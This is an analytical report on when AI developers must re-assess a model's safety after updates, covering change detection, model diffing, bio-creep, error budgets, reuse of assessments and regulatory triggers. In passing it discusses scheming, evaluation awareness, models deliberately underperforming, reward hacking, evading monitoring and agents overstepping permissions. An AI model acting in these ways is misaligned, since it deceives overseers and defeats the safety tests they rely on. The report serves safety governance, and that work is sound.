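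Only 23% of the accessible services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, reported token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It searches for *border inputs*, prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, the model answers such a prompt sometimes with one token and sometimes with the other. Even a tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the answers disappears. In 23 days of monitoring 53 services, the method found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which a provider had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one.

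Neither method can show what changed or whether it matters for safety. A new graphics card and a removed safeguard might look alike. Checking only the first token would also miss some changes, such as a new limit on the length of replies, and a dishonest provider could recognise the test prompts. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a provider that swaps in another model for only some requests, and recommends test prompts that look like ordinary traffic. A company that builds on someone else's model has good reason to rerun its safety tests when one of these methods raises an alarm, but weeks without an alarm are not a substitute for those tests.

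### Comparing the models' internals

Outside monitoring shows that a model has changed, and safety tests show whether it has changed in ways the testers thought to measure. *Model diffing* compares what happens inside the two models to look for changes the testers didn't think to measure. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares this method to the tools that show programmers which lines of code differ between two versions.

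A common tool is the *crosscoder*, which learns one dictionary of internal features for both models. Researchers use it to look for features that only the new model has, then try to work out what those features do. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme produced the version for models with different architectures, says it is not a complete solution, because one comparison can turn up thousands of features unique to one model, and someone has to decide which of them matter.

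Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) report in *Delta-Crosscoder* that earlier crosscoders struggled with narrow fine-tuning, which alters only a small part of a model's behaviour. Their version concentrates on directions that differ between the two models being compared. In ten models trained to have known quirks, it reliably found the features responsible for them. However, a feature found this way may not come from the update. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a check in which researchers adapt the dictionary of features to the new training data and the new model separately, and then to both together. Only features that appear solely in the combined case are likely to have come from the fine-tuning.

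Other methods do not use dictionaries. *Diff Mining* (2026), for example, compares the scores that two models give to every possible next word across a collection of texts. A shift can appear in these scores before it changes any words the model writes, and even in texts unrelated to the new behaviour.

It is not yet clear which approach is best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that researchers have evaluated two leading methods on different kinds of model with different measures of success, so the published results are not comparable. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that having a language model describe the differences between two models' outputs worked about as well as a method based on internal features. A developer could therefore start with the language model's description. If it suggests that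 version 2 has become more willing to guess passwords, the developer can write tests for that. The comparison cannot show that claim C holds, because it does not measure how often any behaviour occurs.

### Bio-creep: how small losses add up

A system can pass a non-inferiority test at every update and still become unsafe, because small increases in its failure rate add up. Suppose the true failure rate for claim B starts at 1% and rises by 0.2 percentage points with each new version. With 4,900 prompts per version and a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points, the chance of passing is about 41% for the first such update and about 27% for the sixth, but a developer whose candidate fails can train another. After six approvals, the failure rate is 2.2% and claim B is false, although no single update raised the rate by more than the tolerance.

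Each drug in a series can be "not much worse" than the one before, yet the latest can be much worse than the original. Medical researchers call this *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied it for diagnostic software that its makers keep updating. They warn that the risk is greater for software than for drugs because software updates are fast and easy.

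The conditions for creep exist in current AI systems. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes an agent for analysing sports data that repeatedly revises its own supporting software. After each round of improvements, the agent tries to simplify the result and keeps the simpler version if a non-inferiority test finds it not meaningfully worse than the version from earlier in the same round. The test limits the loss in each round but not the total loss over many rounds. The improvements may well outweigh the losses, but rare skills could gradually disappear.

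Feng and colleagues simulated several rules for approving updates to software that diagnoses a disease. They judged each version by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it was at most five points worse on each measure and better on at least one. The table gives the average sensitivity of the last approved version in two simulations, each run 50 times.

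| Approval rule | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the steady decline scenario, the manufacturer proposed 200 updates. Each lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 percentage points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between the two. Every proposal was acceptable compared with the version before it. About nine passed under the rule that compared each proposal only with the latest version, and the software ended up missing 28.5% of sick patients instead of 21.2%. Specificity fell by about as much.

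Comparing with the first version prevents this decline but fails in the other simulation. There the first version was poor and the early updates improved on it. Later proposals alternately got worse and better, but nearly all of them still beat the first version, so about 42 updates passed, many of them worse than the version they replaced. For the hypothetical assistant, suppose that version 5, which users already have, lets through only 0.2% of harmful requests. Version 6 could let through 1.2%, six times as many, and still pass a comparison with version 1. If the model has meanwhile become more capable, returning to roughly version 1's failure rate could be dangerous.

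Comparing each proposal with every approved version avoids both failures, because an update has to be acceptable even compared with the best version so far. This rule did well in both simulations but was not the best in either.

An absolute limit also provides some protection. If the developer checks each version against claim B's 2% limit with enough prompts, the rate cannot creep far past 2%. Creep is most dangerous when developers measure a behaviour only by comparison, for example by checking whether a new model has fewer serious flags than its predecessor, because no fixed limit caps the accumulated loss.

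### Error budgets and their cost

Even a good test sometimes approves a bad update, and these mistakes accumulate over many updates. A developer that tests 15 unacceptable updates at the 5% level has about a 54% chance of approving at least one. Feng and colleagues therefore set an *error budget*, a limit on the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, and allowed 0.2 in 15 time points. Each test uses some of the budget because it might approve a bad update, and the developer regains that amount when the test leaves the window.

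If the developer divides this budget equally among 15 updates, each test has a significance level of about 1.3% instead of 5%. Testing claim B then requires about 7,400 prompts per version, up from 4,900. A window that never ended would be stricter still, but the budget would eventually run out and the developer could approve no more updates. Feng and colleagues also tried a variant in which the developer earns extra budget by producing a version that is demonstrably better, but this made little difference in the two simulations above.

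The developer tests the new version against the oldest approved version, then the next oldest, and stops at the first failure. Because the new version has to pass every comparison, each one can use the full level assigned to that update, so comparing with many old versions does not by itself use up the budget. However, the developer has to keep every approved version working, including the tools and serving software it needs, and run them all on the same new prompts.

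Cautious approval rules also delay good updates. In a simulation where every proposal was a clear improvement, approving everything gave an average sensitivity of 79.0% over the whole period. Comparing each proposal with the latest version gave 77.1%, and comparing it with all approved versions gave 75.3%. All three ended at about 80%, so patients lost some of the benefit of early updates but not the final improvement. But if an update fixes a serious vulnerability, a delay of a few weeks could do more harm than a small risk of approving something worse.

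For the same reason, keeping the old version when the new one fails a test is not always safe. Zhang and colleagues make this the automatic response, which is sensible when the old version still meets its claims. But if someone publishes a new jailbreak that works on the old version, the developer may have to choose between two versions that both fail.

The guarantees also assume that the relative safety of two versions stays fairly constant. Feng and colleagues simulated proposals that were worse than the approved model on average but better at certain times. The rule that compared each proposal with all approved versions accepted fewer than one update per run on average, yet final sensitivity was 63.3%, versus 77.3% for never updating. A version of the assistant that handles July's requests well might do badly in September, so a developer should check that its comparison gives similar results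 over different periods before relying on the budget.

### When the developer reuses the test set

Error budgets work only if each test uses data that did not influence the update. Feng and colleagues therefore test each proposed update only on patient data collected after the manufacturer submitted it. AI developers more often reuse the same prompts, because experts may have spent weeks writing them and a fixed set makes versions easy to compare.

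Reusing a test set is harmful even if none of its prompts leak into the training data. Zhang and colleagues created 100 candidate models, all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed, and tested them on the same data. Each had a small chance of passing, but at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% error allowance among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The correction also makes it much harder for each candidate to pass, because the significance level drops from 5% to 0.05%.

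Retesting only the chosen candidate on new prompts takes less testing. If it fails, Zhang and colleagues require the developer to keep the old version and treat any repaired candidate as a new attempt with new data. This stops the developer from adjusting a model until it happens to pass. If the developer of the hypothetical assistant expects three attempts at version 2, it therefore needs three sets of 4,900 prompts, in addition to those it uses during development.

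Feng and colleagues doubt that an automatic rule can run indefinitely without either blocking good updates or letting errors accumulate. They suggest that experts carry out a comprehensive review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. That interval is probably too long for frontier AI. OpenAI made about one change a week in early 2026. At that pace, there would be roughly 100 updates between reviews, and a budget of 0.2 bad approvals per 15 updates would allow one or two bad approvals in that time.

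## When an earlier version's assessment can be reused

A non-inferiority test shows at most that a new version is about as safe as an old one. To support a safety claim with that result, the developer also needs to know that the old version was safe, and why. The developer can then reuse the old version's assessment instead of repeating it.

### The reuse argument

The argument has four premises:

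- the reference version was acceptably safe;
- the new version is no more capable of causing the harm;
- its safeguards are no weaker and its tendencies are no worse;
- the same kinds of people use it, for the same tasks and with the same tools.

If all four are true, the claim still holds. Each kind of claim depends on different parts of the argument.

| Claim | What the developer has to show | What would defeat the argument |
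|---|---|---|
| Inability | The new version is no more capable than a reference version that lacked the ability | A new tool, or a reference version that was safe only because of its safeguards |
| Safeguard | The safeguards stop as much as before, and the answers they miss are no more useful to an attacker | A newly published attack, or a more capable model behind the same filter |
| Behaviour | The new version misbehaves no more often on the tasks that users now bring | Further training, new kinds of task, or more evaluation awareness in the tests |

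Whether an earlier version's assessment can be reused depends on why that version was safe. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help with biological weapons and relies on safeguards to prevent it from doing so. A successor that is slightly worse at biology may still be dangerous, so Anthropic could reuse the claim that safeguards prevent such help, but not a claim that the model is unable to provide it.

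Suppose the developer of the hypothetical assistant builds a smaller, cheaper model called Lite and runs it with version 1's prompt, tools and classifiers. With the safeguards off, version 1 solved 8 of the 100 biology tasks and Lite solves 4. If Lite also does no better than version 1 on other biology tests, claim A holds for Lite too.

Claim B is harder to carry over because Lite refuses less often. It answers 80 of the 1,000 harmful cyber requests, compared with 50 for version 1. If the classifiers still miss a fifth of the answers, 16 get through instead of 10. The reuse argument fails because Lite does worse than version 1, but claim B is still true because its limit is 20. The evidence for it is now Lite's own test, and the safety margin is smaller. For claim C, the developer needs new agent tests, since a less capable model may be just as likely to overstep its permissions.

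### Safe reference models in the EU

The EU's guidance for the most capable models includes a form of the reuse argument. Companies can voluntarily follow the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter sets less demanding requirements for developers whose model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a *safe reference model*. The developer judges this separately for each large-scale risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control.

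A model can serve as the reference if it has been through the Code's full risk assessment and its risks were acceptable, or if it was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025. The developer also has to know enough about the model to make a comparison, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- the developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about;
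- the new model scores no higher than the reference on any of the relevant quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error;
- no known difference in its design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards is likely to increase the risk.

These conditions cover most of the argument for reuse, but some are weak. For example, a model released before July 2025 can qualify without the Code's full assessment. This exemption matters less each month for frontier models, since few new ones will score below a model that old, but it could still help the developer of a small model.

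The benchmark condition depends heavily on the margin of error. If two models are equally capable, the new one has roughly an even chance of scoring higher on any one benchmark. With five independent benchmarks, the chance that it scores higher on none of them is only about 3%. The condition therefore needs some allowance for error, but a developer who tests on very few questions could use a wide margin of error to excuse a real increase in capability. The Code guards against this by requiring a wider safety margin when measurements are uncertain.

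Quick benchmarks mostly measure ability, so the comparison of tendencies depends on the "known difference" condition, and a developer will not know of a difference in tendencies without having looked for one.

Reuse also removes some of the checks that could reveal a mistake. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, notes that a similarly safe model is exempt from independent outside evaluation. The developer also does not have to publish a summary of its safety report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. If the reference model later loses that status, the developer has six months under the Code to find another reference model or meet the full requirements.

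*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three Claude models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the two smaller models, it has little more to do for them. This approach is reasonable for inability claims because Opus is the most capable of the three.

The case for reuse is less convincing for claims about behaviour. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic's automated tests gave misalignment scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5 and 2.79 for Opus 5.5, where higher is worse. The smaller models therefore appeared to behave worse. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautions that evaluation awareness complicates the comparison, and Opus may only look better. Either way, an assessment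 of Opus does not establish how Haiku behaves.

### Evidence from a stronger model

Developers already rely on results from stronger models when they assess weaker ones. Anthropic noted in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.7 that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier, because an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored higher. On Anthropic's index of overall capability, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it.

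If Mythos Preview lacked some dangerous ability, Opus 4.7 probably lacked it too. But Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release. An assessment that found Mythos Preview acceptable for a restricted group of users would not show that Opus 4.7, which was somewhat weaker at hacking, was safe for the public.

The argument for reusing an assessment is strongest when two products share a model, as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 do. The only difference is that Mythos has looser safeguards, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A capability test run with the safeguards off applies to both products if they have the same tools, but good results from a test of Fable's safeguards are not evidence that Mythos is safe.

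If a stronger version of a model can't do a dangerous task, a weaker version probably can't either, but the stronger version's success doesn't show that the weaker one would succeed. This applies to METR's testing of an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, because that version was better at AI research than the released one.

thezvi relies on the harder direction in criticising Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its thresholds for AI research. METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research about 1.9-fold, and possibly up to 3-fold, but the estimate concerned a later internal model. thezvi considers the two models close enough in ability for the estimate to count against Anthropic's decision. That is a good reason to demand more evidence about Mythos 5.2, though it does not prove that the model had crossed the threshold.

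Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an earlier assessment applies to another model. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anyone who wants to apply the assessment to another model can read its main conclusions but cannot check most of the evidence behind them.

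### DeepMind's case and its expiry date

A developer can also apply an assessment to models that it has not built yet. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows why this is difficult. DeepMind claimed that the model cannot cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. It argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and enough *situational awareness*, meaning an understanding of what it is and how people are using it. DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for both abilities and concluded that it did not have both.

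Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months examining this argument (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). They praised it as more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model. But they judged that DeepMind's results gave only moderate support to the claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, and weak support to the claim that it lacked them in real use.

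The review also found gaps that would make the assessment hard to reuse. DeepMind did not specify whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory or guardrails, so nobody could tell whether a later version was being used in the same way. It is also unclear whether severe harm requires stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers with no concealment involved. A later version of Gemini that was no stealthier than 2.5 Pro could still do great damage if it had access to a system like CrowdStrike's.

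According to the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind sets an *alert threshold* below each dangerous level of capability. If a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that any model it develops before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level. This assumption is sound only if capabilities grow between tests by no more than the buffer between the two levels.

Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind is actively trying to increase some of the abilities that would undermine its safety case, because situational awareness makes a product more useful. They recommend that reviewers ask how long a safety case remains valid and why, and that the case state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Both recommendations are sensible, because an expiry date guards against steady growth in these abilities, while a list of warning behaviours can end the case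 early if an ability appears suddenly.

### How large the buffer has to be

METR measures capability with a *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Over t months, they therefore grow by a factor of

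2^(t/3.6)

Over six months, the growth factor is 2^1.67, or about 3.2. To find the alert threshold, the developer divides the dangerous level by the growth factor expected before the next test. For illustration only, the table uses a time horizon of 40 hours as the dangerous level.

| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 33 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 22 hours |
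| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 13 hours |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 4 hours |

The best public models in METR's November report had horizons of up to 27 hours. At the same rate of growth, they would reach 40 hours in about two months, so a developer with such a model could not wait six months to test again.

An old growth rate can make a buffer far too small. Suppose the developer set its alert threshold when time horizons were doubling every seven months. With tests every six months, it would have allowed for 1.8-fold growth and set the threshold at 22 hours. If the doubling time then fell to 3.6 months, a model just below that threshold would have a successor at 40 hours in just over three months.

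The buffer also has to allow for errors in measuring the current model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, which keeps the six-month growth factor between about 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Human completion times vary from person to person, and a systematic error as large as that variation would shift the horizons 2.3-fold in either direction. Allowing for a true horizon 2.3 times the measured one lowers the alert threshold for six-monthly tests from 13 hours to about 5.5.

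Random error can be even larger. In April 2026, Understanding AI reported that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the dangerous level were 40 hours, the model might already have been well past it, or about 11 months away at the November growth rate.

No one has shown that stealth or skill in biology grows at the same rate as the length of software tasks that models can complete. There is some evidence of rapid growth in AI research skill. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March. This is consistent with METR's result, but the estimates are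 too rough to confirm the 3.6-month figure.

A time horizon measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time. An attacker who can try a task repeatedly may need a success rate of only 5%, which the model will reach on longer tasks. A developer should therefore define the dangerous time horizon using the success rate that is enough to cause the harm.

For biology, the first difficulty is often that nobody has published the score from which to measure the buffer. Anthropic had teams of experts work on a difficult biological problem with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its higher threshold for biological risk. thezvi agrees but asks what score would have crossed that threshold. Without an answer, an outsider cannot tell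 whether another rise of the same size would use up the buffer.

### What could show "no more capable"

The reuse argument would be much easier to check if one number measured a model's overall capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a candidate in November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen. Its logarithm, called the *loss*, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

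OpenAI measured loss mainly on its own internal code, where it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measures until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The proposal is about slowing development, but it suggests a simple rule for reuse, in which a new model counts as no more capable than the reference model if the two have the same loss.

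Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after the first stage of training. IT之家 reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on the capability index that Anthropic uses.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
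|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule based on loss would have let o1 reuse GPT-4o's assessment, although o1 scored 15.5 points higher on this index. That is more than a year of progress at the rate of Anthropic's models, which had gained about 13.6 points a year. Under the same rule, GPT-4.5 would have counted as the most capable of the four models, although o1 and o3 both scored higher. thezvi also notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, despite almost three years of progress between them.

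Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity misses the gains from reasoning, and that different companies' figures are hard to compare because they train and test on different data. Comparison is easier when a developer is deciding whether to reuse an assessment, because it can test both of its own versions on the same text. But perplexity misses the effects of reinforcement learning, which is a serious flaw because many updates consist largely of further training after pretraining. An equal loss is therefore a poor reason to keep relying on an old assessment, although a lower loss is a good reason to stop.

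Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss would be easy to game and could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which risks reward hacking. Kaplan would rather combine benchmarks of finished models with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and have outside auditors work inside the companies.

The index in the table is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, it uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing, to combine many benchmarks into one score. In a common form of the method, a model with capability C has an expected score on a benchmark of difficulty D of

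1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model does not have to take every benchmark, because the method can estimate C from whichever scores exist. This is convenient for tracking progress, but two models can have the same C even if neither has taken a biology test.

The index is also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If Anthropic's version uses a comparable scale, that interval covers about six months of progress at Anthropic's earlier rate.

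Even two models with the same index score can have very different abilities. One may be strong at programming and the other at biology. If a developer had shown that the programming model could not carry out some biology task, the equal scores would be no reason to think that the biology model could not do it either.

For an inability claim, the developer therefore has to compare the two versions on the harmful capability itself. For claim A, the developer runs both on the biology tasks with the safeguards off, gives both the best available prompts and tools, and checks that the new version is not deliberately underperforming. Loss and the capability index are easy to measure and can still serve as warning signs. If either improves markedly while the biology score stays flat, the developer should question whether the biology test is reliable before reusing the old assessment.

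## When developers and regulators require a new assessment

Company policies, the EU's Code of Practice and several laws contain *re-assessment triggers*, which are events or measurements that oblige a developer to repeat part or all of a safety assessment. The five main triggers are the passage of time, a certain amount of computing power used in training, a measured level of capability, a "material" or "substantial" change by the developer, and an incident. The companies' own frameworks came first and, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

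### Elapsed time

A fixed time interval is the easiest trigger to check, because nobody has to judge whether a change matters, and missed deadlines are the easiest failures to detect. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, originally required a full round of tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round three days late in 2024, and that some of its tests lacked basic ways of bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. That was a reasonable response to the quality problem, but if capabilities follow METR's time horizons, they now grow about 3.2-fold in six months.

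The new rule also did not specify how often Anthropic would check whether six months of improvements had accumulated, only that it would do so "routinely". *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that a promise to do a full assessment at least every six months would be better. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied that they did not understand the objection. The critic was right about the wording, since a developer could go well past six months without a full assessment and still comply.

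Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, replaced this with a firm schedule. The company publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months, covering the models that were public on a *coverage date* up to 30 days earlier. A model released the day after a coverage date might not appear in a report for about seven months, and one released and withdrawn between two coverage dates might never appear at all. In practice Anthropic also publishes system cards, and the one for Fable 5.1 came out 18 days after the August 2026 report.

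A regular review can find problems that no change would have prompted anyone to look for. No one noticed for eleven months that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were missing, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the report in which the company disclosed the problem. Scheduled reviews can also miss problems, as the company's previous report, in February, missed this one.

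Regulators set regular deadlines in case nothing else triggers a review. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers update the safety report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, or if they will release a more capable model within a month. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks once a year. They must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they have told the state about.

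### Training compute

The early company frameworks also measured *effective compute*, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a model performs as well as one trained with the older algorithms and four times the computing power, its effective compute has grown fourfold. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, a fourfold increase since the last fully assessed model required a new full assessment. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, set the threshold at twofold, and Google DeepMind's, from 2024, set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase.

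How often such a trigger fires depends on the pace of progress. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a k-fold increase takes

12 × ln k / ln g months

Anthropic's 2026 policy gives an illustrative baseline of ninefold growth a year, from threefold increases in both computing power and algorithmic efficiency. It defines double the rate of progress as two years of that growth in one year, or 81-fold growth.

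| Trigger | Time to reach it at 9-fold growth | Time to reach it at 81-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Fourfold (Anthropic, to 2025) | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

Anthropic's six-month limit would come before its compute trigger at the baseline rate but after it at the doubled rate, so using both was sensible. Anthropic also measured compute from the last fully assessed model, so smaller increases accumulated. Two 2.5-fold increases, for example, make a 6.25-fold increase, which exceeds the compute trigger.

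A compute trigger catches large new training runs but misses almost every other change, including changes to system prompts, tools and safeguards, and much of the effect of reinforcement learning. A developer could stay under Anthropic's limit by stopping at a 3.9-fold increase. The 2025 policy stated that "no further testing is necessary" below the limit and within the six months, although the officer in charge of the policy could still order an assessment. The 2026 policy has no compute trigger.

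Lawmakers still use compute because they can set a threshold before anyone trains the model. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use compute to decide who is responsible for a modified model. A company that modifies another's model becomes the legal provider of a general-purpose model if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

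The one-third rule keeps small firms from taking on a large developer's duties because of a minor adjustment, but it would be a very weak safety trigger. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with a fine-tuning run that used a tiny fraction of the original training compute. A company can make such a change, or one that uses 30% of the original compute, without becoming the provider.

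### Measured capability

A capability trigger depends on test results, so it can catch gains from reinforcement learning or better tools. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds. A model with *High* capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model with *Critical* capability could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI needs safeguards during its development.

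GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence of this on 18 August 2026. The company had paused reinforcement learning for deployment for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Two weeks after reporting the preliminary evidence, OpenAI confirmed the finding in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

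The trigger worked in that OpenAI changed its plans before releasing the model. But a rule about safeguards during development helps only if the developer tests early enough, and by August OpenAI already had a model with these abilities. The company was also rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that dated mostly from 2023.

It can be hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows. A model crosses it, for example, if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, the doubling is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research, and further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than twofold. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97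 from figures in the unredacted version.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. No available measurement can confidently distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a developer whose model is near such a threshold can defend either answer.

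Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, concluded that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day, Anthropic stated in a filing to investors that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the system card is about one model and the filing is about the company's rate of progress. Taking forecasts into account is wise because a benchmark trend shows faster research only after the research has happened. But Anthropic redacted some of those forecasts, along with other evidence, from METR's assessment.

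A developer can stay below a capability threshold by testing weakly, choosing tests that the model does badly on, or redefining the threshold. Anthropic revised its definition for automated research in April and again in July 2026. The July version clarifies that steady or slowing progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic had a substantive reason for the change, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and it recorded the change publicly. Still, a threshold constrains a developer less if the developer can revise it while approaching it.

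Capability triggers also cover only the risks on their list. Anthropic's policy requires a separate analysis between Risk Reports when the company releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. Its core list covers chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings and automated research. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that this list leaves out cyberattacks, though Anthropic tests for them separately.

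Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. The 30 days begin with that determination, so a company that took two months to reach it would have three months in all.

### Material and substantial changes

A rule about "material" changes can cover any kind of change, including a new tool or a new group of users. The most detailed version is in the EU's Code of Practice. A developer must update its safety report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. Examples include further training, new tools, more computing power during use, new kinds of use, serious incidents, and discoveries that cast doubt on earlier tests. A developer that deliberately changes the model must complete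 the new assessment before releasing the change. This rule comes closest to the tracing that Kelly and McDermid recommend, because the developer starts from the justification and identifies what has undermined it.

Company frameworks use similar wording for a narrower purpose. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to an update that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks the company's existing safeguards report does not address. Fine-tuning access, a release of the weights or a significant new feature can count, as can an incremental update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model, and another for any later version of that model that has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Neither framework's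 wording clearly covers an update that makes a model more reckless but not more capable.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. A large developer must include a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments. Each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A developer could therefore define the term as a new pretraining run and release fine-tuned versions for a year without another report. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows SB 53.

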